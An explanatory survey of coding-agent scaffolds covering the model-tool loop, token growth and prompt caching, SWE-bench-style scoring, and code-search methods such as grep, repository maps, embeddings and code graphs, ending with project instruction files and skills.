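# Agent scaffolds for software engineering: how they select context, provide tools, use tests and keep track of a task

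## What a coding-agent scaffold does

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work in a repository, the folder of source files, tests and settings that makes up a software project. Given a bug report, it can find the faulty code, change it, run the tests and return the result without a person directing each step. The model itself only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its input, runs the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to the model and decides when to stop.

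Much of the literature from 2026 calls the same thing a "harness". *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the software layer that turns a model into a working agent by surrounding it with tools, memory, permission limits and feedback. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. Where it separates them, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" means the finished product, with its terminal interface and permission system. It also warns of an unrelated term, "evaluation harness", which means a program that runs agents on test tasks and scores them.

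### Tokens, tool calls and the loop

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. It has to hold the model's output as well as its input, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent. Recent Claude models have windows of one million tokens.

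The model acts through tool calls. With each request the scaffold sends a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the parameters that the tool accepts. When the model needs something done, it writes a structured request such as this one, which asks for a text search through the repository:

`{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": ["grep", "-rn", "parse_duration", "."]}}`

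The model's request has no effect until the scaffold parses it and runs the command. The scaffold then adds the output to the conversation as a tool result and calls the model again. This cycle is often described as reason, act, observe, because the model works out what to do next, requests an action, and reads the result. Here, a turn is one model call together with the action it requests and the result. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from a user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.) The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on turns or spending.

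### One bug report, turn by turn

Suppose a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text such as "45m" into a number of minutes. A user reports that `parse_duration("1h30m")` returns 60 instead of 90, and a maintainer passes the report to an agent.

Before the first call to the model, the scaffold assembles a preamble of the system prompt (standing instructions on how to work) and the tool definitions. The definitions can be long. Anthropic's set of browser tools alone adds about 6,600 tokens to a request. Codex also inserts other material before the user's message, including the folders the agent may write to, any instructions from the user or project, and the current working directory. The bug report comes last. If all of this comes to 7,000 tokens, the attempt might run as follows (the token counts are invented but plausible).

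| Turn | Input (tokens) | What the model requests | What the scaffold appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | Search for `parse_duration` | Three matching lines, with file names and line numbers |
| 2 | 7,300 | Read `durations.py` | The text of the file |
| 3 | 9,700 | Run the reported example | The output, 60 |
| 4 | 10,000 | Replace part of the function | A confirmation and the changed lines |
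| 5 | 10,600 | Run the test suite | 23 passes, one failure and its error message |
| 6 | 12,100 | Edit the function again | A confirmation and the changed lines |
| 7 | 12,600 | Run the tests and the reported example | 24 passes and the output, 90 |
| 8 | 13,000 | No tool; a closing message | Nothing, and the loop ends |

The file that arrives in turn 2 contains the cause. The function stops at the first number followed by a unit, so it reads "1h" and ignores "30m". The edit in turn 4 makes it find every such pair and add them up. This fixes the reported case but breaks an existing test, which checks that meaningless text such as "abc" produces an error. The new version finds no pairs in that text and returns 0. The model uses the failure message from turn 5 to restore the error in turn 6.

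Everything in the right-hand column stays in the input. At turn 8 the model still receives the search results from turn 1, though they stopped being useful long before. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, part of the documentation for its agent Claude Code, explains that the model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold sends the system prompt, the project context and every earlier message and tool result each time. The conversation is only 13,000 tokens long by the last turn, but the eight inputs total 82,300 tokens.

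### The arithmetic of a growing input

A simple formula describes this growth. Let P be the size of the preamble, with the task text counted in, let d be the number of tokens that each turn adds, and let T be the number of turns. The first input has P tokens, the second P + d, and the input at turn t has P + (t − 1)d. Adding up all T inputs gives:

total input = TP + dT(T − 1)/2

With P = 7,000, d = 2,000 and T = 50, the first term is 350,000 and the second is 2,450,000, for a total of 2.8 million tokens. The largest single input, at turn 50, is 105,000 tokens. An attempt can therefore use millions of input tokens in total while staying far below the limit of a million-token window. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so an attempt of 100 turns needs 10.6 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

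A large tool result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. If the agent reads a 5,000-token file in turn 2, the file goes back to the model in each of the 48 turns that follow, which adds 240,000 tokens to the total. Reading the same file in turn 48 adds 10,000.

Measurements of real attempts are consistent with this. Research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that most tokens and most of the cost come from accumulated context rather than from the text the model generates. Failed attempts also cost more than successful ones. Neither d nor T is known when a task begins, and the model can't estimate them reliably. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own token use before starting a task and found this very hard even for leading models.

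Prompt caching greatly reduces the computation this repetition requires. The provider saves its computation for the start of an input and reuses it when the next input begins in exactly the same way. This suits an agent loop, where each input is the previous one with something added at the end. Any change to the earlier text forces the provider to recompute everything after it. Bolin lists several changes that cause cache misses in Codex, including switching models and changing the set of tools mid-conversation. Codex once had a bug that caused cache misses by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. When a setting such as the working directory changes, Codex now appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text.

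In the 50-turn example, caching cuts the cost of input from $11.20 to just over a dollar with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 per million to write tokens to the cache and $0.20 per million to read them back. Without caching, all 2.8 million input tokens are charged at the ordinary rate. With caching, the provider writes each of the 105,000 distinct tokens once, for about $0.53, and reads the other 2.695 million from the cache, for about $0.54. This assumes that no pause between turns outlasts the cache, which by default expires after five minutes without use on Anthropic's ordinary API billing. The model's output costs another $0.50, at 500 tokens a turn and $20 per million.

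Caching does not reduce the number of tokens in the input. A cached token still takes up room in the context window and still influences the model's output, whether or not it is useful. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens than another may also cost more to run if it keeps changing the early part of its input. In January 2026 Codex was still sending the whole history over the network with every request. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers, describes two later changes, a connection that stays open and an interface that converts only the new text into tokens. Both save work around the model but do not shorten the history that the model has to process.

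### How benchmarks score a patch

Most controlled evidence about scaffolds comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The best known is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real open-source projects where somebody reported an issue and a developer later merged a fix. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to files.

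Hidden tests then score the patch. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, describes two sets of tests, both derived from the developer's original change. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must continue to pass. In the duration example, a test that "1h30m" gives 90 would be fail-to-pass, and the older test that "abc" raises an error would be pass-to-pass. If the agent had stopped after its first edit in turn 4, its patch would have passed the first test but failed the second, and the task would have counted as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes both sets.

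Four benchmarks matter most for research on scaffolds:

- SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked.
- SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in more programming languages, also with human checking. OpenAI now recommends it over Verified.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent an instruction in English and a sandboxed computer. The work may involve debugging a failure or changing a configuration, typically takes between 1 and 20 minutes, and ends with hidden tests.
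- FeatureBench asks for new features in existing repositories, where SWE-bench mostly asks for repairs. It too scores the result by running tests.

Agents can pass the tests without solving the issue correctly or on their own. Gorinova and colleagues collect several audits of SWE-bench. One, by Aleithan and colleagues, reported a 33% rate of solutions leaked in the issue text and a 31% rate of passes under inadequate tests. Another, by Wang and colleagues, found that 7.8% of patches counted as resolving their issues failed tests that the projects' own developers had written, and that 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. Not all of those differences are mistakes, since a bug often has more than one good fix. Gorinova and colleagues also object that tests modelled on a single solution can reject a valid alternative. Outside the benchmarks, maintainers accepted between 35% and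 64% of agents' proposed changes in a collection of 456,000, when headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%.

These flaws distort absolute scores more than comparisons between scaffolds, because two scaffolds that run the same model on the same tasks face the same leaked hints and weak tests. They still distort some comparisons. For example, if an issue already names the faulty file, a better search method is unlikely to raise a scaffold's score much.

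Leading models are now mostly tested on harder benchmarks. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argues that most coding benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that top scores bunch near the ceiling. FrontierCode grades whether a patch is good enough to merge, and gives zero to any solution that misses an essential criterion. In Cognition's results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's own comparison, reported in Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same comparison put Fable 5.2 ahead on FrontierSWE v2, another newer test, with 69.9% against 65.5% for Astra. Terminal-Bench has also been revised several times, and scores on different versions are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses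 version 4.0.

More computation does not always improve results. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max", but it scored lower at "Max" than at "Xhigh", the cheaper setting just below it. These figures depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a different scaffold can change them.

### What thirteen scaffolds have in common

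Benchmark scores don't show how a scaffold works. To find out, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds for *Inside the Scaffold*. He chose them from 22 candidates because they were built for coding, had readable code and differed in design. They include popular tools such as OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, and research systems such as SWE-agent and Agentless. Rombaut examined one fixed version of each and described it on 12 dimensions in three layers: how the agent decides what to do next, how it interacts with code and the machine, and how it manages context, state and models. He cites file paths and line numbers for each claim so that others can check it.

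The loop described above is the main control structure in seven of the 13 scaffolds. Rombaut calls it ReAct, after a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. Eleven of the 13 combine two or more basic patterns, for example by adding a cycle of testing and repair or by starting again after a failed attempt.

The number of tools varies widely: Aider, in which the user chooses the files, gives the model none, while Moatless Tools has 37 kinds of action. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its own actions gives it some way to read, search, edit and execute code. Much of the variation comes from how finely the designers divide these four abilities. Moatless Tools has separate actions for finding a class, a function and a snippet of code, while mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, does everything through a single shell tool.

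Agreement on four abilities may not be very impressive, because any scaffold with a shell has all four automatically. Rombaut argues that designs converge where the work leaves little choice. Nobody can fix a bug in an unfamiliar repository without first finding and reading the code. But designers also copy one another, as Rombaut concedes about editing tools. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same scaffolds three months apart and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's vocabulary for one extension feature word for word. A feature that appears in many scaffolds may therefore have spread because it works or because a popular product had it.

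Scaffolds differ most in how they handle the growing history. Rombaut counts seven strategies for compaction, which means shortening the history to fit the context window. At one extreme, mini-SWE-agent has none and crashes when the window overflows. Several scaffolds have a model summarize the history once it passes a certain length, and Cline also lets the model decide when to do so. Scaffolds differ just as much in how they store state, their record of what has happened so far. Aider overwrites old messages with a summary and loses the originals. OpenHands keeps a permanent log of events and selects what to show the model from it, so it can shorten the model's view without deleting anything. Rombaut reasonably takes this variety as a sign that nobody has yet found the best approach.

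One limit of the study is that Rombaut worked alone, with help from language models whose observations he checked against the code. He also had to leave out Claude Code because its maker had not published the source. Barbaste and colleagues partly fill that gap with a study of 11 systems, six of which Rombaut also covers, that includes Claude Code by using a source snapshot that had been circulating. A larger limit is that both studies deliberately did not measure performance. Rombaut's reason is that existing scores mix the effect of the scaffold with those of the model, the prompt and settings such as spending limits. Source code can show what designers chose, but testing whether a choice helps requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of the scaffold and keeps everything else fixed, including the model.

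Eight parts of a scaffold can be varied in this way: the methods for finding relevant code; the project instructions and memories it loads; the tools it offers; the format it uses for file edits; the feedback it returns from checks and tests; the order of steps and the number of attempts; the compaction of a long history; and the plans, progress records and subagents (separate model conversations that each take on one piece of work) that keep a long task on course.

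## How the agent finds the relevant code

Localization means finding the files, functions and lines that a task requires changing. In the duration example, the agent found the faulty file with a single search for `parse_duration`, because the bug report named the function. Many reports are less helpful. If the user had written "long trips show the wrong length", the agent would first have had to guess which words the code uses for trips and lengths.

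Scaffolds find the relevant code in two ways. Some give the model general search commands and let it navigate. Others prepare a representation of the repository, such as an index or a graph, and either put part of it in the prompt or let the model query it. Eight of the 13 scaffolds that Rombaut studied rely on general commands, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Scaffolds that fix the order of the work in advance are more likely to prepare a representation. According to Rombaut, this is because they can process the repository first, and they need to because the model isn't free to explore.

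### Navigating with search commands

An agent that navigates on its own relies mostly on three operations. The `grep` command prints every line that matches a pattern, `find` lists files by name, and a read command shows all or part of a file. The model picks a likely word from the task, searches for it, opens one or two of the matching files, and uses the names it finds there for the next search.

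Searching with grep takes no preparation and works in any language, including on configuration files that a code parser would skip. The results reflect the current files, including the agent's own edits. But grep only matches text, so it can't find code whose wording the model hasn't guessed. A common word such as `process` may return hundreds of lines, all of which stay in the history. Grep also doesn't distinguish a function's definition from the calls to it. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes agents that stopped at the calls and never reached the private function that implemented the behavior.

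### Repository maps, syntax trees and graphs

Aider gives the model no search tools, so it supplies an outline of the repository instead. It builds this repository map in five steps:

1. Parse every file with tree-sitter, a parser that handles many programming languages, and record which symbols (functions, classes and so on) each file defines and which it uses.
2. Build a graph with an arrow from each file to the files whose symbols it uses.
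3. Rank the files with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages.
4. Give extra weight to names that appear in the conversation and to files that the user has added to it.
5. Take entries from the top of the ranking until they fill a fixed token budget, and put them in the prompt.

PageRank gives a file a high score if other high-scoring files refer to it. Each file passes its score along its outgoing arrows in proportion to their weights, and the algorithm repeats this until the scores settle. Suppose `cli.py` calls `parse_duration` from `durations.py` three times and also uses three symbols from `colors.py`. If the weights count uses, each of the two files receives half of the score that `cli.py` passes on. Aider multiplies the weight of a name by 10 when the conversation mentions it, so mentioning `parse_duration` raises the share of `durations.py` to 30/33, or 91%. The factor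 is 50 for files in the conversation.

Aider takes time to build the map at the start because it has to parse the whole repository. The map can also make caching less effective. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) dropped Aider from a cost comparison because Aider rebuilds the full prompt on every turn.

AutoCodeRover lets the model query the code's structure. It parses each Python file into a syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts, such as methods inside a class. A query for methods named `process` returns only their definitions, whereas grep would also return calls, comments and unrelated variables. The model describes in ordinary language what to look up, and a second model call turns that into a structured query. The search can run for up to 15 rounds. A separate phase then writes the patch without any search tools, so the model can't look up code it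 missed.

A code graph records the connections between parts of the code, such as which function calls which. Prometheus stores one in a database, with nodes for files, syntax elements and passages of text. It covers 20 programming languages and gives the model ten tools for moving through the graph. CodeGraph is an open-source tool that other scaffolds can add. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes its queries. The query with the largest output returns the source code of every matching symbol, along with its callers and dependencies, while another returns only the symbol's type, location and signature. Other queries list a function's callers, everything that depends on a symbol, or the test files that cover a source file.

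Some scaffolds use a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition. RepoNavigator gives the model a single "jump" tool of this kind for Python, and OpenCode has experimental support for such lookups. The results are usually exact, but the model must already have a name to look up.

All of these methods analyze code without running it, so they can miss connections that form only at run time. For example, a Python program can build a function's name from pieces of text and then call that function. Grep may miss the call too, but a graph can mislead the model by appearing complete.

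### Embedding search and stepwise narrowing

Embedding search, also called semantic or dense search, finds code by meaning instead of by matching words, so a query about "trip length" can find code that only uses the word "duration". The scaffold first cuts the repository into chunks. An encoder model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the model sends a query, the scaffold converts it in the same way and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness between vectors u and v is their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Moatless Tools is the only one of Rombaut's 13 scaffolds that offers the model embedding search as a tool.

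*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of similarity search over chunks of code. A chunk boundary can split a function or separate a method from its class. Finding a class's parent requires an exact name, but the search returns only near matches. In a large repository, many passages resemble one another, so a query may return many that are plausible but irrelevant.

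The index also goes stale as the agent edits the code. SuperCoder, the scaffold that Bhola and colleagues tested, handles this by re-indexing only the chunks that have changed. It also removes deleted files from the results and flags outdated ones.

Agentless runs a fixed pipeline in which the model narrows its search first to files, then to classes and functions, and finally to lines. Each stage receives only what the previous one selected, which keeps the prompts small. But if the first stage misses the right file, the later stages cannot find it.

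### Fault localization from test runs

If at least one test fails, the scaffold can use test runs to estimate where the bug is. It records which methods each test executes and looks for methods that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. AutoCodeRover does this with the Ochiai score, a formula from older research on automatic debugging:

score = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

Here ef is the number of failing tests that run the method, nf is the number of failing tests that don't, and ep is the number of passing tests that do. Suppose three tests fail. A method that all three run, along with one passing test, scores 3 / √(3 × 4) = 0.87. A method that the same three run along with 97 passing tests scores 3 / √(3 × 100) = 0.17. The second could be a logging function that nearly every test uses.

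AutoCodeRover uses test runs to score methods in the code and shows the model the top five as advice. None of the other scaffolds Rombaut covers uses test runs this way. The technique needs a failing test, which bug reports often lack, so the agent would have to write one first. It also gives low scores to bugs in shared code that most passing tests run.

### Search subagents

The main agent can delegate searching to a search subagent, which has its own context window. The main agent writes a question, such as where the project validates durations, and the subagent runs the searches, reads the files and returns a short answer. If the subagent reads 30,000 tokens and returns 500, it keeps 29,500 tokens out of the main agent's context. Over 40 more turns, that saves the main agent about 1.2 million input tokens, though the subagent's own turns also use tokens.

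When a main agent delegates a search to a subagent, the short answer it gets back can be wrong or leave out something important. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared an agent that delegates its searches with a single agent that uses embedding search, testing both on questions about whole repositories with four language models. The embedding agent answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the delegating agent 46.2%. Each correct answer also cost less than half as much with embeddings. The largest share of the delegating agent's failures, 41.8%, happened at the hand-off between the main agent and the subagent, and these usually ended in a confident wrong answer.

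That experiment changed both the search method and the delegation at once. Hand-off failures occurred on about 22% of all questions, more than the 19-point gap between the two designs, so the result is stronger evidence against careless delegation than against grep. The experiment also tested question answering, where the agent never runs the code and has no failing test to expose a mistake.

Results for repair are more favorable but come from a vendor. The company Morph reported that adding its WarpGrep search subagent raised resolve rates on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Subagents also need clear instructions about when to stop. In the system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), early explorer subagents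 kept rereading the same files until the developers added stop conditions.

### Keyword search against embeddings

Embeddings usually score well above keyword search on code-search benchmarks, yet many agents do well with grep. To find out why, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings with keyword search on 1,265 descriptions of real changes in ten Python projects. For keyword search it uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The paper scores each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the files that the developers edited are near the top of the first ten.

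Much of embedding search's advantage over BM25 came from how the test was set up. On issue texts from SWE-bench Verified, embeddings led by 0.121 when both methods searched chunks of 1,000 characters. The lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files, which suits it better. On developers' descriptions of their own proposed changes, embeddings still led by 0.059 to 0.125. Counting edited test files as correct answers increased the lead, because embedding search tends to rank test files highly.

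The rest of the advantage depended on wording. Xue and colleagues divided the queries into quarters by how rare the rarest word was that each query shared with the right file. Embeddings scored 0.125 higher than BM25 in the quarter where that word was most common, and 0.046 lower in the quarter where it was rarest. Small changes in phrasing could reverse the result. For one change to the pandas library, the developer's original title contained the words "DOC" and "docs", which pulled BM25 towards documentation files. BM25 ranked the right file eighth, while embeddings ranked it first. With a rewritten description, BM25 ranked the file first and embeddings ranked it seventh.

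A language model can compensate for a vaguely worded query by guessing the names used in the code. When Xue and colleagues had a model add likely identifiers, file names and error terms to each query, BM25's score on the SWE-bench issues rose from 0.498 to 0.613. Plain embedding search scored 0.532. An agent does much the same when it chooses its own search terms. These public projects may have been in the model's training data, so its guesses could be worse on private code.

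Combining BM25 and embeddings worked better than using either alone. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each file 1/(k + rank) points for its place in each method's list, where k is a constant, and adds up the points. On 539 queries that Xue and colleagues had held back, fusion scored 0.551, against 0.533 for embeddings and 0.432 for BM25. They also built about 30 systems that tried to pick the better method for each query. Only one showed a clear gain during development, and it did not detectably beat fusion on the held-back queries.

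The differences between search methods nearly disappeared when an agent used them. Xue and colleagues ran SWE-agent on 96 tasks with four kinds of search: a shell with grep, a keyword index, an embedding index, and a router that picked between methods. How often the agent edited exactly the right set of files varied by only about 4 percentage points across the four. On a subset of 30 tasks, the same measure ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model. An agent can search again when its first query fails, which probably reduces the value of a better first ranking. The experiment covered only 96 tasks and did not test the patches, so it could have missed a modest effect on the resolve rate.

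### Structural maps against plain search

*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of structural methods. It keeps the agent (Claude Code) and the model (the small Haiku 4.5) fixed and adds one of five maps of the code: a syntax tree, a call graph, a graph of which files import which, an index of comments and documentation, or a hybrid of the other four. The table gives the results for finding the faulty file for each of 152 Linux bug reports and for solving 253 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

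| Map | Linux: right file in top ten | Linux: tokens per task | SWE-bench Pro: resolve rate | SWE-bench Pro: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 1.01 million | 49.0% | 3.12 million |
| Syntax tree | 75.7% | 0.75 million | 50.6% | 2.45 million |
| Call graph | 77.0% | 0.68 million | 46.2% | 2.31 million |
| Imports | 75.7% | 0.63 million | 49.4% | 2.41 million |
| Documentation | 77.0% | 0.66 million | 44.3% | 2.53 million |
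| Hybrid | 82.9% | 0.61 million | 50.6% | 2.59 million |

Every map helped the agent find Linux files and saved between a quarter and two fifths of the tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, the maps saved 17% to 26%. Most of the savings came from reading fewer files, because a map query returned the relevant code directly. With the best maps, the agent solved only four more SWE-bench Pro tasks than with plain search, and Sepidband and colleagues ran each task once, so chance could explain the difference.

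The maps were less useful where finding the code was not the main difficulty. When agents wrote tests to reproduce a bug, all five maps used more tokens than plain search, and the call graph lowered the success rate from 44.7% to 37.9%. But for security fixes, the call graph raised the success rate from 28.9% to 34.3%. Security tasks often include a record of the function calls that led to a crash, which gives the agent a place to start in the graph.

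Each map helped only when it recorded the connections leading to the bug. In one Linux case, the system froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers below the visible symptom. The call graph led the agent to the right file, which plain search had not found after 42 actions. In another case, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. The driver loaded its firmware without a direct call, so the graph led the agent elsewhere, while keyword search ranked the right file first. The documentation index worked poorly for reports that described only a crash, because they contained no useful words to match. No map helped much with new files, settings files or repository-wide replacements.

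The experiment tested the maps together with instructions to use them, and on the repair tasks the scaffold also forced agents with a map to query it once before any ordinary reading. This matters because models may ignore such tools when they have a choice. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* reports a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks in which agents with an optional call-graph tool mostly used grep. To address this, it proposes CodeAnchor, which writes facts such as a function's callers into the source files as short comments, where grep will find them. *LARGER* (2026) also delivers graph information through the agent's ordinary text search, on the grounds that separate graph tools break up the search loop.

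Bhola and colleagues found a larger effect on repair. They ran SuperCoder with Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks, three times each, with and without two tools that search an index of embeddings, keywords and calls. The index raised the average resolve rate from 41.9% to 50.4%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The cost of each attempt stayed about the same, so the cost per solved task fell from $2.84 to $2.30. Most of the gain came from Go projects, where the rate rose from 29.9% to 47.1%, while in Python it rose only from 45.5% to 47.6%.

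There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Bhola and colleagues work for SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder. Second, SuperCoder with the index scored 8.5 points higher than SuperCoder without it, but only about 5 points higher than OpenCode, a competing scaffold with ordinary search tools and no index, which resolved 45.3%. That smaller gap was not statistically significant. The index may have helped partly by making up for weak plain search in SuperCoder.

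Their localization result looks even stronger, but its scoring rule can favor the index. The first five files the agent reached included a correct one in 84.5% of attempts with the index and 44.3% without it. The rule counts files that appear in grep's output but ignores those that appear only in the index's results, so a long grep listing can push the correct file out of the first five in a way that a long list from the index can't. The resolve rate doesn't depend on this rule.

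Two comparisons favor the plain terminal. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a terminal and asked it to name the functions that a fix should change. They scored its answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of the right functions that the agent named) and precision (the share of the named functions that were right). The terminal agent scored 61.8, against 43.6 for the same model in RepoNavigator with its jump tool. The scores for finding the right files were closer, at 82.0 and 79.9. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* reports that LocAgent, an agent built around a code graph, scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Lite, 23.7 points below a grep-based agent.

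Both comparisons are between whole scaffolds, so details unrelated to search can greatly affect the scores. The terminal agent's score for files fell from 82.0 to 0.8 when it wasn't reminded to submit its answer through the required tool. Sutawika and colleagues also showed that training can improve terminal search. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for naming the right files, modules and functions, and it reached a function score of 40.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained for RepoNavigator.

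### Finding the code and fixing it

Better search only raises the resolve rate if the agent makes good use of what it finds. *ContextBench* (2026) measures both. Developers marked the code needed for each of 1,136 tasks, and the benchmark compares this with the code that an agent inspects. On a subset of 500 tasks, five scaffolds with GPT-5 gave these results:

| Scaffold | Main way of finding code | File recall | File precision | Resolve rate |
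|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 68.2% | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Stepwise narrowing with embeddings | 60.9% | 35.2% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Dedicated file and search tools | 72.6% | 53.7% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Dedicated file and search tools | 73.3% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Code graph | 71.7% | 33.6% | 51.2% |

Prometheus resolved the most tasks despite having the lowest precision. The minimal scaffold had by far the highest precision but ranked fourth in tasks resolved. The three scaffolds with the highest recall also had the three highest resolve rates, so missing a necessary file seems to do more harm than reading several unnecessary ones. But the scaffolds also differ in many ways other than search, and five scaffolds are too few to establish a pattern.

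Reading too much still wastes tokens. In the most extreme case that Sepidband and colleagues describe, the bug report named the faulty file, but the agent with the documentation index kept exploring and used 27.7 times as many tokens as plain search to reach the same answer. Extra material may also distract the model. On 18 security tasks, the agent succeeded with the call graph but failed with the hybrid map, which contains the same calls and more. In 14 of those tasks, it edited the same file both times.

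Supplying the right files at the start would avoid much of this exploration. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested this in a pilot with 45 samples. Agents given files from a search tool at the start identified the relevant files better and explored less than agents given random files. Agents given the correct files did much better still, so current search tools could be improved considerably.

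Studies of failed attempts differ on how often localization is the cause. Rombaut cites a 2025 study in which Ceka and colleagues examined five agents and concluded that finding the bug was the main bottleneck. More recent evidence suggests that agents more often fail at writing the fix. On SWE-bench Pro, Sepidband and colleagues examined the 124 cases in which an agent with a map failed a task that the plain agent had solved. In 100 of them, the agent with the map found the right place but wrote a wrong patch. These cases exclude any task that plain search could not handle, so they understate localization failures.

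In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, each with a correct fix that changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In 10 of the 12 it made its change at the wrong level of the program, usually treating a symptom instead of the cause. Mehtiyev and Assunção chose these tasks for their small fixes, so the results provide little evidence about changes spread over many files, where Bhola and colleagues found that an index improved localization most.

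One of the 12 involved matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution setting, and a bug caused it to save the doubled value. Every time a user saved and reopened the chart, the resolution doubled again. The agent opened the right file and identified the doubling, but edited four other files to prevent it. The developers' three-line fix, in the file the agent had already read, restored the original value before saving.

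## Project instruction files and memory between tasks

Some facts about a project are hard to find by searching its code, such as which of several test commands works or which conventions the maintainers insist on. Scaffolds therefore load text about the project before the model starts searching. Developers supply most of this text in instruction files and skills, but some scaffolds also let the agent save notes for later sessions.

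### Instruction files

An instruction file is a short document, usually in the top folder of the repository, that the scaffold adds to the model's input at the start of every session. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, while Codex and several other scaffolds read `AGENTS.md`. For the duration library, the file might contain these lines:

```
Run the tests with `pytest tests/unit`.
Return durations as whole minutes.
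Raise ValueError for text that contains no duration.
```

The last line could have prevented the mistake in turn 4, when the agent's first edit returned 0 for "abc".

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code puts the text of instruction files in a user message directly after the system prompt, under a notice that the model must follow it exactly. Codex also uses a user message and wraps the text in a tag that marks it as instructions. Both place the user's personal instruction file before the project's. The model thus receives the files as instructions, whereas it receives the project's code as a tool result.

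The text of an instruction file costs little to include. In the 12 projects studied in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), developers' files averaged 641 words, or about 855 tokens. Including a file of that length in each of 50 turns adds about 43,000 input tokens, which with caching cost just over a cent at the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier. The actions the agent takes in response to the file can cost much more.

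Most projects that configure an agent use an instruction file and little else. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar et al., 2026) searched 32,564 established GitHub projects and found agent configuration in 2,853. Of these, 90.6% had instruction files, while only 158 had skills and 131 defined subagents. Many projects kept their instructions in one place, with 301 `CLAUDE.md` files mainly pointing to `AGENTS.md`, which Claude Code did not yet read when the study was done in February 2026.

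### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, such as preparing a release. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, begins with a name and a short description, and the folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The scaffold first shows the model only each skill's name and description, and the model loads the full text when the description matches the task. This is called progressive disclosure.

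Suppose a project has 20 skills, each with a 50-token description and 3,000 tokens of instructions. The descriptions add 1,000 tokens to every turn, whereas loading everything would add 61,000. Once the model loads a skill, its instructions stay in the history like any other text.

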